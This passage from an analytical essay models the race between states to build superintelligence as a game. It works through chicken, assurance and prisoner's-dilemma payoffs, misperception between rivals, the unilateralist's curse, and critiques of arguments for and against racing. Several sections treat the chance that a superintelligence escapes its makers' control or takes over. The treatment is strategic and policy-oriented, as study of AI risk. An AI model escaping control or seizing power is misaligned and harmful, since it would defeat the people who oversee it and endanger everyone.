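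With the chicken payoffs in the table, if only one state races, it expects 0.7, the other expects −0.2, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each would race one time in four. Both would race one time in sixteen, and neither would race more than half the time. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 6 per cent, and each state expects 0.4, compared with an average of 0.25 when only one is sure to race. Agreeing on who goes first, though sensible at Stein's crossroads, makes disaster more likely here and leaves the two states worse off on average, because it guarantees that one of them races.

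The effect of compounding depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, unlike the gain from joining a race in the simpler model. If a catastrophe is valued at −20, restraint is the best reply to a racer once a second racer has more than about a 2.4 per cent chance of spoiling a safe outcome. All four games are still possible, but at much lower risks. For example, the game is chicken if a lone racer has a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a joint race has a 5 per cent chance. A government that fears extinction above everything else therefore has good reason to stay out of a race, but only if it believes that its own participation adds at least slightly to the danger.

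Whether a state should join the race also depends on its chance of winning. If catastrophe is valued at −2, a state with a 10 per cent chance of overtaking its rival has little to gain and would stay out if joining added more than about a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning would accept an added risk of up to about 31 per cent. When competition itself is dangerous, the weaker state therefore has more reason to give way, though the two may disagree about which is weaker.

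### Whether the danger lies in the technology or in the haste

Suppose a government's advisers tell it that a race with its rival would have a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The government also needs to know what the risk would be if only one country raced. If that risk is also 40 per cent, because nobody knows how to control such a system however slowly it is built, the government is in an assurance game. If it is 10 per cent, because most of the danger comes from rushing, the government is in a game of chicken. The joint race is worth −0.5 in both cases, but holding back while the rival races is worth −0.8 in the first and −0.2 in the second. A government that expects its rival to race should therefore race in the first case and hold back in the second.

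The source of the danger also affects what a government should tell its rival. If the technology itself is the danger, a state gains by convincing its rival of this, because the rival will then no longer want to race even if the other state holds back. If haste is the danger, even a state that plans to race has a reason to warn its rival, since a frightened rival is more likely to stand aside. The rival may therefore discount the warning, even if it is true.

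People who warn about superintelligence emphasise different causes of the danger. According to International Business Times, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares argues that everyone dies if anybody builds superhuman AI with present methods. On that view, a second racer can hardly make matters worse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put more weight on competition. He described the company's staff as well aware of the stakes but locked in a race to get there first. He was talking about companies, and he didn't say in his complaint how safe a laboratory without competitors would be. Both explanations can be true, and a high risk with one racer combined with a still higher risk with two leads to harmony.

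The closest thing to a measurement of the risk of losing control is a survey of a panel of AI experts from May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert estimated a 2 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

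The survey did not isolate the effect of haste, because its scenarios differed in how powerful AI becomes as well as in how fast it progresses. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The question also did not mention rivalry between states, and progress could be rapid under a single developer or slow despite a race.

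Even precise estimates of the risk might not settle which game the states are in, because that also depends on how bad catastrophe would be. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk were 2 per cent with one racer and 10 per cent with two. If catastrophe were valued at −2, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma. If it were valued at −20, they would narrowly be in harmony, since racing alone would be worth 0.58 to a state and joint restraint 0.6.

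## When each state trusts its own system more than its rival's

In the examples so far, every superintelligence carried the same control risk, whoever built it. But a government can question its own engineers and read its own test results, while it knows its rival's safeguards only from what the rival publishes and what spies can find out. Each government could easily conclude that its own system is fairly safe and its rival's is dangerous.

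### A separate estimate for each system

Suppose each state puts the risk of losing control at 5 per cent for its own system and 50 per cent for its rival's. The illustrative payoffs are unchanged, with joint restraint (R) worth 0.6 and catastrophe −2. A state that races alone faces only the risk from its own system, so T is still 0.85. A state that holds back while its rival races faces the risk from the rival's system, so S is −2 × 0.5, or −1. In a joint race each state finishes first half the time, so P is the average of T and S, or −0.075. Since T > R > P > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

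Each government in this example puts the chance that a joint race ends in catastrophe at 27.5 per cent, the average of its estimates for the two systems. The governments disagree only about whose system is more likely to cause it. If each thought that both systems carried a 27.5 per cent risk, a joint race would look just as dangerous to them, but racing alone would be worth only 0.175 and they would be in an assurance game. You therefore can't tell which game a government is in by asking how likely it thinks a race is to end in disaster.

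The table shows what happens as the two estimates change, if both states think the same way.

| Risk of own system | Risk of rival's system | R | T | P | S | Gain from joining a race (P − S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.375 | −0.1 | 0.475 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.85 | −0.075 | −1 | 0.925 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.85 | −0.575 | −2 | 1.425 | Prisoner's dilemma |
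| 27.5% | 27.5% | 0.6 | 0.175 | −0.19 | −0.55 | 0.36 | Assurance |
| 50% | 5% | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | Harmony |

Even if each state is certain that its rival's system would escape, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to race alone depends only on a state's own system, and it disappears at the same 13 per cent as before. The rival's system matters only when the rival races, and then fear of it is a reason to race harder. A state that finishes first wins the prize and also stops its rival from finishing a system that might have ruined them both. In this model the gain from joining a race is

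P − S = ½ × [(1 − own risk) + (rival's risk − own risk) × severity],

where severity is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, here 2. When the two risks are equal the second term vanishes, which is why severity had no effect on this gain in the simpler model. When a state trusts its own system more, a worse catastrophe gives it a stronger reason to join the race. The last row of the table has the estimates of the second row the other way round. States that trusted their rivals' systems and doubted their own would hold back whatever the other did.

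This reasoning assumes that the race ends when one state finishes. If the loser could still complete its system, winning would not protect anyone from that system. For a state that puts the chance of escape at 5 per cent for its own system and 50 per cent for its rival's, the gain from joining the race would drop from 0.925 to about 0.19. For a state certain that its rival's system would escape, the gain would be zero. A government that races to prevent its rival's mistake must therefore also expect that winning will let it shut down the rival's project.

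### What kind of alarm favours restraint

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite the more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year. Their model assumes that the harm from losing control has an objective value that is the same for both states, and they leave differences in the states' beliefs to future work.

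When a state estimates the risks from its own system and its rival's separately, the effect of alarm depends on what people are alarmed about. If they come to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, Roussel and colleagues have a point. Suppose a state puts the risk at 5 per cent for its own system and 50 per cent for its rival's. If catastrophe is worth −20 instead of −2, the state values racing alone at −0.05, so it prefers joint restraint and is in an assurance game. But it would have to be at least 88 per cent sure of its rival's restraint for holding back to be the better choice, compared with 42 per cent if it put both risks at 5 per cent.

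If people become more afraid of the rival's system in particular, that only strengthens the case for racing. A politician who warns that the other country's AI could escape control is giving voters a reason to hurry, even if the warning is sincere. For a given severity, the temptation to race alone falls when people doubt the system being built at home. The polls that Roussel and colleagues cite were about AI in general, so they can't show whether respondents had their own country's systems in mind.

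### An optimist and a pessimist

The two states may also disagree about the technology. Suppose A thinks that any superintelligence, its own or its rival's, has a 5 per cent chance of escaping control, and B thinks the chance is 30 per cent. A's expected payoff is higher if it races, whether B holds back (0.85 against 0.6) or races (0.375 against −0.1). B does better by doing whatever A does, whether A holds back (0.6 against 0.1) or races (−0.25 against −0.6). If B knows A's estimate, it knows that A will race, so it races too. A then expects 0.375 and B expects −0.25, although each would have got 0.6 if both had held back.

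Frightening B further would achieve nothing as long as B thinks its own participation adds no danger. The outcome changes if A's estimate rises above 13 per cent, so A, the confident government, is the one worth persuading. That is harder because B races as fast as a confident state would. Its behaviour hides doubts that A ought to consider as evidence, and A may conclude that B's experts share A's optimism.

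B could also offer A a concession in return for restraint, perhaps on trade, that gains A as much as B loses. If the concession is worth between 0.25 and 0.5, A will prefer joint restraint to racing alone, and B still will too. But A would do best by accepting the concession and racing in secret.

### What a state thinks its rival believes

If both states are pessimists who put the risk of any system at 30 per cent, they are in an assurance game. With these payoffs, each should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 41 per cent likely to do the same. But neither can see the other's estimate. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is an optimist who will race regardless, A should race too, despite its doubts about its own system. A's view of what B believes is a *second-order belief*, and here it affects A's choice more than A's own view of the danger does.

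Even if A learned that B was just as worried, A might still race because it feared that B thought A was an optimist. The same doubt can recur at each further level. For example, A may know that B knows A is worried, but doubt whether B knows that A knows this.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an example of a second-order belief changing someone's decision. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He thought the discovery a threat to mankind and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by this account he set off Britain's atomic bomb project. His belief about the Germans was enough to change his decision, even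 if he still thought the weapon a threat to mankind. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat.

In *When Misperception Matters* (1982), Stein found that mistakes about a rival's preferences matter less often than historians suppose. A state with a dominant strategy will follow it even if it misreads its rival, so the mistake affects only what it expects to happen. In the crisis between the United States and Japan in 1940 and 1941, for example, President Roosevelt wrongly expected Japan to back down, but in Stein's view he would have stood firm anyway. An optimistic state would likewise race to build superintelligence whether it thought its rival was confident or terrified.

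Misjudging a rival's intentions can be decisive for a state that wants to do what its rival does, which Stein calls a reciprocator. If a reciprocator wrongly believes that another reciprocator is determined to fight, the two will fight when they could have cooperated. Two frightened governments make this mistake when each thinks the other is an optimist. The opposite mistake helps, because if each wrongly believes that the other would hold back no matter what, both hold back.

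Stein describes another combination as "ripe for disaster". One state has already decided what to do and the other is waiting to see what its rival does, but each assumes that the other is like itself. In the AI case, A might distrust its own system so much that it would hold back even if B raced. Because A assumes that B has already decided too, it doesn't try to prove that it has stopped. B races because it was looking for that proof and didn't find it.

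He adds that a reciprocator whose rival has misread it has every reason to reveal its real preferences. But an optimist may have reason to imitate a reciprocator. It would like its rival to stand aside, since racing alone is worth 0.85 to it and a joint race only 0.375. The easiest way to achieve this is to claim, as an honest pessimist would, that it doubts its own system and will stop if its rival does. The rival therefore can't tell from words alone which kind of government it is dealing with.

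### Making doubt common knowledge

To be sure of joint restraint, the two pessimists need *common knowledge* of their doubts. Each must know that the other is worried, know that the other knows it is worried too, and so on. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that two rational agents with the same prior beliefs must reach the same estimate of the risk once their estimates are common knowledge. If governments met these conditions, A and B could not each keep insisting that its own system was ten times safer than the other's. But governments rarely start with the same priors, and each has to judge whether the other's stated estimate is honest. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often disagree about a project even after seeing the same evidence and discussing it at length.

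Shared evaluations are one possible source of common knowledge. If officials from both countries watched the same tests on both countries' models, each side would learn the results and see the other learn them. But either side could explain away the results. If B's model did well, A might suspect that B had prepared a special version for the test, and if it did badly, A might take that as proof that B is careless. A might also withhold its own best model from testing to avoid revealing how far ahead it was.

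Accidents are harder to dismiss as propaganda, because neither government arranges them. But an accident usually happens in one country first. If it happened in B, A might raise its estimate of the risk from B's system from 50 to 80 per cent and leave the estimate for its own at 5. The accident would then increase A's gain from joining a race from 0.925 to 1.225. If A instead took the accident as a warning about its own methods and raised the estimate for its own system from 5 to 15 per cent, its payoff from racing alone would fall to 0.55 and it would prefer joint restraint.

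Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) gives reasons to expect A to learn the wrong lesson. He argues that decision-makers fit new information to what they already believe, especially when it is ambiguous, and that they tend to attribute a rival's unwelcome behaviour to its motives and overlook their own part in provoking it. A would therefore be inclined to blame the accident on B's recklessness rather than on the pressure of racing against A. Jervis thinks some of this resistance to evidence is rational, because no theory could survive if people abandoned it at every awkward observation. But when the astronomer Lalande noticed in 1795 that a star had apparently moved, he thought this unreasonable, so he crossed out one observation, put a question mark beside the next, and missed the chance to discover Neptune. An engineer who expects a safeguard to work might dismiss a strange test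 result in the same way.

Joint research could produce evidence that applies equally to both sides. If scientists from the two countries found a flaw in a training method that both used, neither government could easily treat it as the other's problem. Each might still suspect the other's scientists of exaggerating the flaw to slow its progress, or believe that its own engineers had since fixed the flaw. Successful research could also tempt states to race again. If joint work reduced the risk of any system from 30 to 10 per cent, the value of racing alone would rise from 0.1 to 0.7, above the 0.6 each state gets when both hold back, and an assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that had been holding back might then both race and expect only 0.25 each.

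*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, includes opposing arguments about how to reach a shared view of the danger. Kreps thinks the greatest risk is a long period in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could produce consistent expectations and a common understanding of the risks. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is dangerous because rivals cut corners on safety and security. The collection's editors also ask whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. In the model here, transparency helps two pessimists who mistake each other for optimists. If one of them really is an optimist, transparency only confirms that it will race.

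A government that has sincerely decided to hold back may not see the need for any of these measures. Jervis argues that states which aren't hiding their intentions tend to assume that others can read them. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both wanted to limit which targets they bombed. Each knew its own reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly thought the other side understood them. A state that halted its largest AI project but kept a smaller one for defence could likewise assume, wrongly, that its rival understood why.

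### Overconfidence and the unilateralist's curse

Stein found that misperception doesn't affect a state with a dominant strategy, but that finding covers mistakes about a rival's preferences. A mistake about the safety of a state's own system changes what the state itself prefers. Suppose the true risk of any system is 30 per cent but both governments estimate it at 5 per cent. They will act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and each will expect a payoff of 0.375 from a race whose actual expected payoff is −0.25. If they had known the true risk, they would have been in an assurance game and might have held back.

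Research on war suggests that leaders do make errors of this kind, though it concerns enemies and battles more than machines. American Heritage's *Optimism in War* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Jonathan Renshon, who argue that psychological biases lead leaders to exaggerate their adversaries' evil intentions, misjudge how those adversaries see them, and be too sanguine when fighting starts. Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) lists military overconfidence among the ways misperception can lead to war. Jervis (1988) warned that statesmen could come to see very dangerous policies as safe. His earlier article, however, questioned whether wishful thinking is as common as people suppose, because he thought people more often see what they expect than what they want. By that reasoning, a government's confidence in its AI system would depend less on its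 ambitions than on what its engineers had taught officials to expect.

Scholars also disagree about how much harm misperception does. According to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, it raises the risk of war more often than it lowers it, and both false optimism and false pessimism can cause wars. Stein objects that studying only the crises that ended in war distorts the picture, because it leaves out the mistakes that kept the peace. Jervis thinks that states see others as more hostile than they are, but he doesn't conclude that they should always correct for this. They may consider a needless arms race less dangerous than trusting the wrong rival.

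Even if no government were overconfident on average, the most confident one could still start the race. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. They imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone, and any of them can take an action that affects the whole group. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The highest estimate therefore determines whether anyone acts, and a bad overestimate becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. In one of their examples, the action does harm equal to the typical size of the errors. A single agent would take it about 16 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one agent takes it rises to 29 per cent with two agents and about half with four.

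The same arithmetic applies to control risk. Suppose the true risk is high enough that no state should want to race alone, but each state has a one-in-four chance of underestimating it so badly that it wants to do so anyway. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one state wants to race is 44 per cent with two states and 76 per cent with five. These figures would be lower if states made similar errors, as they probably would if they shared methods and read the same research. On the other hand, when one state races in an assurance game, the others join in, whereas the other agents in the original model only suffer the consequences.

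States also have selfish motives that Bostrom and colleagues leave out. In their model the action is worth the same whoever takes it, but much of a superintelligence's value to a government comes from controlling it. In that respect the race is more like an auction. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes the related "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. The state that wins the race to superintelligence may likewise be the one that most underestimated the risk. The unilateralist's curse can also work against a treaty. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when an agreement needs every party's consent, the party with the lowest opinion of it can block it, so a universal ban would depend on whichever necessary state thought worst of it.

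Bostrom and colleagues propose that each agent become less willing to act alone, by asking what the action would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group. In one version of their model, an agent on its own should act on any estimate above zero, but one of two agents should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and one of four for an estimate above 1. They admit that history doesn't clearly support such caution, since much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission in arguing against them. But the past benefits of dissent are a poor guide to an action that could be impossible to undo, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is more severe in such cases.

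For governments, the larger obstacle is self-interest, because a state that discounts its own optimism may lose to a rival that doesn't. Bostrom and colleagues offer a more encouraging precedent from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar the following February and agreed on guidelines. But no laboratory could have hoped to dominate the others by breaking it.

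## The argument that the race is a trust dilemma

Unlike a laboratory that broke the Asilomar moratorium, a state that broke a ban on superintelligence might hope to dominate its rivals. People who favour racing usually start from that prospect. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from it too in *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024), but conclude that states should hold back. The paper responds to proposals for an American superintelligence project modelled on the Manhattan Project. A commission that advises the US Congress on China had just called for a similar programme to acquire AGI.

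In what they call an internal critique, Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want to race and try to show that, if those assumptions are true, a race is too dangerous for either side to want. They don't argue that superintelligence is coming or that anyone would lose control of it. Anyone who rejects the assumptions can ignore the conclusion, but also loses the reason for racing that depends on them.

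### From a decisive advantage to joint restraint

Katzke and Futerman find two assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome every rival's forces, including nuclear deterrents. They quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If the advantage were smaller, a state could accept finishing second and catch up later.

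They argue that an advantage this large would need a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match or sabotage a project whose benefits arrived slowly. The advantage would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, a shorter version of the argument in AI Frontiers, suggests that superhuman cyberattacks might do this.

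The other assumption is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. International relations scholars call this last idea defensive realism. Such a state races because it can't tolerate being at a rival's mercy, not because it wants to expand.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that losing control of such a system would be catastrophic, and also more likely. A system that could defeat every army would threaten the survival of its own maker if nobody controlled it. To give a decisive advantage, it would also have to outclass rival AI systems, which suggests that its abilities had grown extremely fast, perhaps because AI systems were doing the research. Engineers would have little time to develop new safeguards, and the old ones might not work on a much stronger system. A race makes this worse by drawing people and money away from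 research on control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same pressure, and adds that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

Katzke and Futerman infer that each state would rather have both hold back than race alone, but would race if its rival did. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, or assurance game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

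### How much danger follows from the advantage

The claim about severity is nearly true by definition, but a military advantage might belong to the state rather than to the software. If a superintelligence designed weapons that the state's factories built and its soldiers operated, an escaped system would have the designs but not the weapons. Katzke and Futerman could answer that much of a superintelligence's military value comes from its ability to act on its own. A government that kept people in charge of every weapon might be safer from its own system, but it would give up some of the lead it was racing for.

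The inference that progress would be rapid is less secure. They think a leader is unlikely to pull away gradually, because rivals would see defeat coming and intervene, and because know-how would spread across borders. Both reasons could fail. Rivals might not dare to attack a nuclear power, for instance, and might be unable to buy the best chips. A slower route to the same advantage would give engineers more time to test their safeguards.

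Some people doubt that anyone could keep a decisive lead. *Data-centre slowdown*, a November 2026 opinion piece in Mint, predicts that the first company with a fully self-improving model will gain perhaps a month or two before others catch up, and notes that Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind American ones. If states could not keep a decisive lead either, the premise that Katzke and Futerman share with their opponents is false. Nobody would need to race for dominance, but states could still compete for smaller gains, such as economic growth, and the internal critique does not count against that. Katzke and Futerman accept this, saying that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

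Even if a decisive advantage does require rapid progress, the claim that this would make superintelligence "harder to control" does not establish how likely loss of control is. If the risk were 1 per cent with slow progress and rapid progress multiplied it by five, the two states would estimate it at 5 per cent, and at that level the illustrative model still gives a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman explicitly take no position on the probability of losing control.

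Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 per cent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. At 50 per cent, racing alone would be a bad bet even for a government that thought defeat as bad as extinction, because the model's threshold for such a government was 40 per cent. But his estimate assumes that everybody hurries, so it may overstate the risk from one state racing alone.

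### What the preference for restraint depends on

According to Katzke and Futerman, both states would prefer joint restraint if there were a "non-negligible" chance that building superintelligence would lead to war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. In the illustrative model, by contrast, joint restraint beat racing alone only when the control risk passed 13 per cent. Katzke and Futerman need no such threshold because they assume that states care only about survival. If survival scores 1 and ruin scores 0, whether the ruin comes from a runaway system or a victorious rival, then joint restraint is worth 1 and racing alone is worth 1 minus the control risk. Joint restraint is therefore better at any risk above zero.

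So the ranking depends mostly on the premise about states' motives and only a little on the technology. If a government thinks a safe win would bring it more than survival, such as wealth or a permanent end to the rivalry, there is a threshold again.

Even governments that want only to survive may face a prisoner's dilemma, because a treaty isn't perfectly safe either. Suppose both states hold back now, but the treaty has a 15 per cent chance of collapsing later and leaving one of them at the other's mercy. To a state that fears this, joint restraint is worth 0.85, while racing alone at a control risk of 10 per cent is worth 0.9. If both states see things this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Such a state prefers joint restraint to racing alone only if the control risk exceeds the risk that the treaty will fail it. Defenders of restraint can reply that the years gained would go into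 research on control, which would make any later race less dangerous. That research would reduce the risk of losing control of a system, but not the risk that a rival wins the race.

Katzke and Futerman's own numerical example ends with the United States building superintelligence. The country is close to success and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system if the United States stops, and it considers a Chinese advantage as bad as loss of control. It builds because that gives it a 90 per cent chance of avoiding both outcomes, compared with 80 per cent if it stops.

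They use the example to explain how a rational state could gamble with human survival, and it doesn't contradict their conclusion. If the United States were certain that China would hold back, it would stop, because stopping would be completely safe. In the example it is 80 per cent sure of China's restraint, but it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure for stopping to be the better choice.

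The payoff table in the paper suggests something much easier. It reads:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman say that a player does better to defect against a defector, but their payoff table matches this only if the column player's payoff comes first. R is then 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, which is an assurance game. Game theorists normally put the row player's payoff first. Read that way, the table gives a player 10 for cooperating and 0 for defecting if the rival cooperates, and 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting if the rival defects. Cooperation is then dominant and the game is harmony, in which trust doesn't matter. The order looks like a printing error that doesn't affect the reasoning.

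The sizes of the numbers matter more. With R at 10 and T at 2, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. The example required over 90 per cent because its T and P are higher. On a scale from 0 for certain ruin to 10 for certain survival, building is worth 9 to the United States in the example whatever China does, so T and P are both 9. In the table they are only 2 and 1, which means that a state that races has at least a four-in-five chance of ruin. Katzke and Futerman may have meant the numbers only to show an order of preference, but their later argument that verification could be far from perfect depends on the sizes.

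### War and tyranny as further reasons

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a race could lead to war between great powers as well as loss of control, and that a successful project could destroy democracy in the country that ran it. Either war or the loss of democracy could make racing unattractive even if engineers had solved the problem of control.

If China believed that an American project was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or, in the extreme case, tactical nuclear weapons. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines a similar forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction".

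Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely because the project needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either. It could stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the research, but that would give them more reason to attack.

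Unlike loss of control, the risk of war lowers the value of racing alone more than the value of a joint race, because a state far ahead of its rival invites attack, while two evenly matched states have less reason to fight. In the illustrative model, suppose that control is certain but that racing alone carries a 20 per cent chance of a war as bad as a catastrophe, worth −2. The value of racing alone falls from 1 to 0.4, below the 0.6 for joint restraint. A joint race is worth 0.5, and a state that holds back while its rival races still faces defeat or war. The result is an assurance game even though neither state fears losing control of its AI.

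However, the most likely attacks seem to be limited ones, because the attacker hopes to avoid a full-scale war, and these would do the victim much less harm. If an attack only wrecked the project and left the racing state with a payoff of 0.4, the state would still gain by racing alone unless the attack was more than two-thirds likely to succeed. Nuclear war would be far worse for the racing state than sabotage, but a threat of it is hard to believe. The two-by-two game also leaves out the option of sabotage. A state that can stop its rival by force risks less by holding back, so it needs less trust in its rival to do so.

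Superintelligence may create a danger of war even if it would not be decisive. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, accept that a dramatic shift in the balance of power may be technically impossible, but point out that rivals might take extreme preventive action if they merely perceived American AI as a severe threat. They suggest that the United States could reduce this risk by giving its rivals evidence that it would never use such systems to threaten their existence as states. This restraint is narrower than refusing to build the system, and would lower the risk of war without changing the risk of losing control of the system.

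The argument about democracy is that a system strong enough to dominate other countries would also let a company, a project leader or part of the security services dominate their own. Katzke and Futerman think that such a system would make a coup far easier, and that a race would exclude the public from decisions because it demands speed and secrecy. If these dangers made a safe win worth no more than joint restraint, no state would want to race alone, however low the risk of losing control.

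But this argument fits poorly with the premise that states care most about survival, since a state can survive the loss of its democracy. The people who decide whether to race may also be those who would gain power. The argument also applies mainly to democracies. A ruler who already faces few checks would lose less, though he might worry about which subordinates controlled the system. If fear of tyranny restrained only one of the two states, the other would still race, and the first would probably race in response.

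Together, these dangers can make joint restraint preferable to racing alone even when neither would do so by itself. In the illustrative model, racing alone is worth 0.85 with only a 5 per cent control risk and 0.7 with only a 10 per cent risk of a ruinous war. Both values are above the 0.6 for joint restraint. With both risks present, the value drops to about 0.57, so a government that considered each risk separately would race even though it would prefer joint restraint if it counted both.

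### Other arguments for restraint

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also deny that racing is dominant. They model the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, cautioning that only the order of their payoffs matters. They object that racing has worse downsides and a smaller upside than its supporters believe. These objections lower T, as Katzke and Futerman's do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

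This last point applies even to a state that would like to race alone. In the previous section, the optimist A put the control risk at 5 per cent and the pessimist B put it at 30. A raced because racing was its best reply to anything B did. But if B can watch A and respond before the race is over, A can't expect to race alone. It has to choose between joint restraint, worth 0.6 to it, and a joint race, worth 0.375, so it should hold back. The reasoning fails if A can race in secret, or if B is also an optimist and would race whatever it saw.

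Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But each country can choose only its own restraint, which in an assurance game is rational only if it expects the other to do the same. Their companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), is therefore important to the case, because it argues that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

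*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, makes a weaker claim than Katzke and Futerman do. Like Roussel and colleagues, it argues that a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest under specific conditions, but treats whether the world now meets those conditions as a separate question. This claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require the ranking to hold for every informed state.

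Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, goes further than any of them. Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, he claimed that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower any government and threaten humanity with extinction. If every government agreed, none would want to race alone, and a treaty would need no penalties. Yet he also wants the treaty's members to use export controls and sanctions against any country that tries to build superintelligence. He can hold both views because he thinks most policymakers don't yet take the danger seriously. Penalties would deter governments that misjudge their own interests, at least until they recognize the danger. But a country confident enough to race would probably also reject the treaty's account of the danger, and members would have to treat it like any cheat.

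Some people who support a deal still want to compete more widely. In testimony to a US House committee, Beall (2025) called for the American military to adopt AI rapidly and said America would out-compete China commercially and militarily. But he also said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that a narrow agreement with China might be possible with suitable verification. His position is close to Katzke and Futerman's distinction between seeking a technological lead and racing to superintelligence. That distinction is harder to maintain in practice if the same chips and researchers serve both purposes.

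### The case for racing

Not all supporters of racing think it is safe. In the newsletter article *AI acceleration*, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that Aschenbrenner believes researchers can solve alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) but sees extreme risks in an international race through a period of explosive progress. Aschenbrenner also fears permanent authoritarian control if China gets superintelligence first. Pethokoukis compares this with a scenario by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which a worldwide totalitarian regime lasts forever and ends humanity's potential almost as completely as extinction would.

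Someone who holds these views expects a fairly high chance of keeping control and thinks defeat is about as bad as extinction. Both beliefs make racing more attractive. The physicist Arthur Compton thought extinction was worse. Recalling the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Katzke and Futerman argue that even a state that considers defeat and extinction equally bad should prefer a world in which neither side builds the system.

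Supporters of racing can grant that and still want to race. According to Katzke and Futerman, some of them admit that a race is harmful but consider cooperation so unlikely that an American victory is the next best thing. Katzke and Futerman call this confused, because the harm from a race is what makes an agreement worth having. This criticism is too harsh, because in an assurance game, a state that has good reason to expect its rival to race should race as well, even if it would much rather have an agreement. The disagreement is then about whether China would keep an agreement, which can't be determined from the payoffs.

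David Sacks, a senior adviser to President Trump on AI, has publicly made this objection to a slowdown agreement with China, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Someone in an assurance game, who would hold back if he could be sure of his rival, could say this, but so, just as easily, could someone in a prisoner's dilemma who wants to race in any case and finds distrust a convenient reason. Only Sacks's reaction to an offer of reliable verification would show which position he holds.

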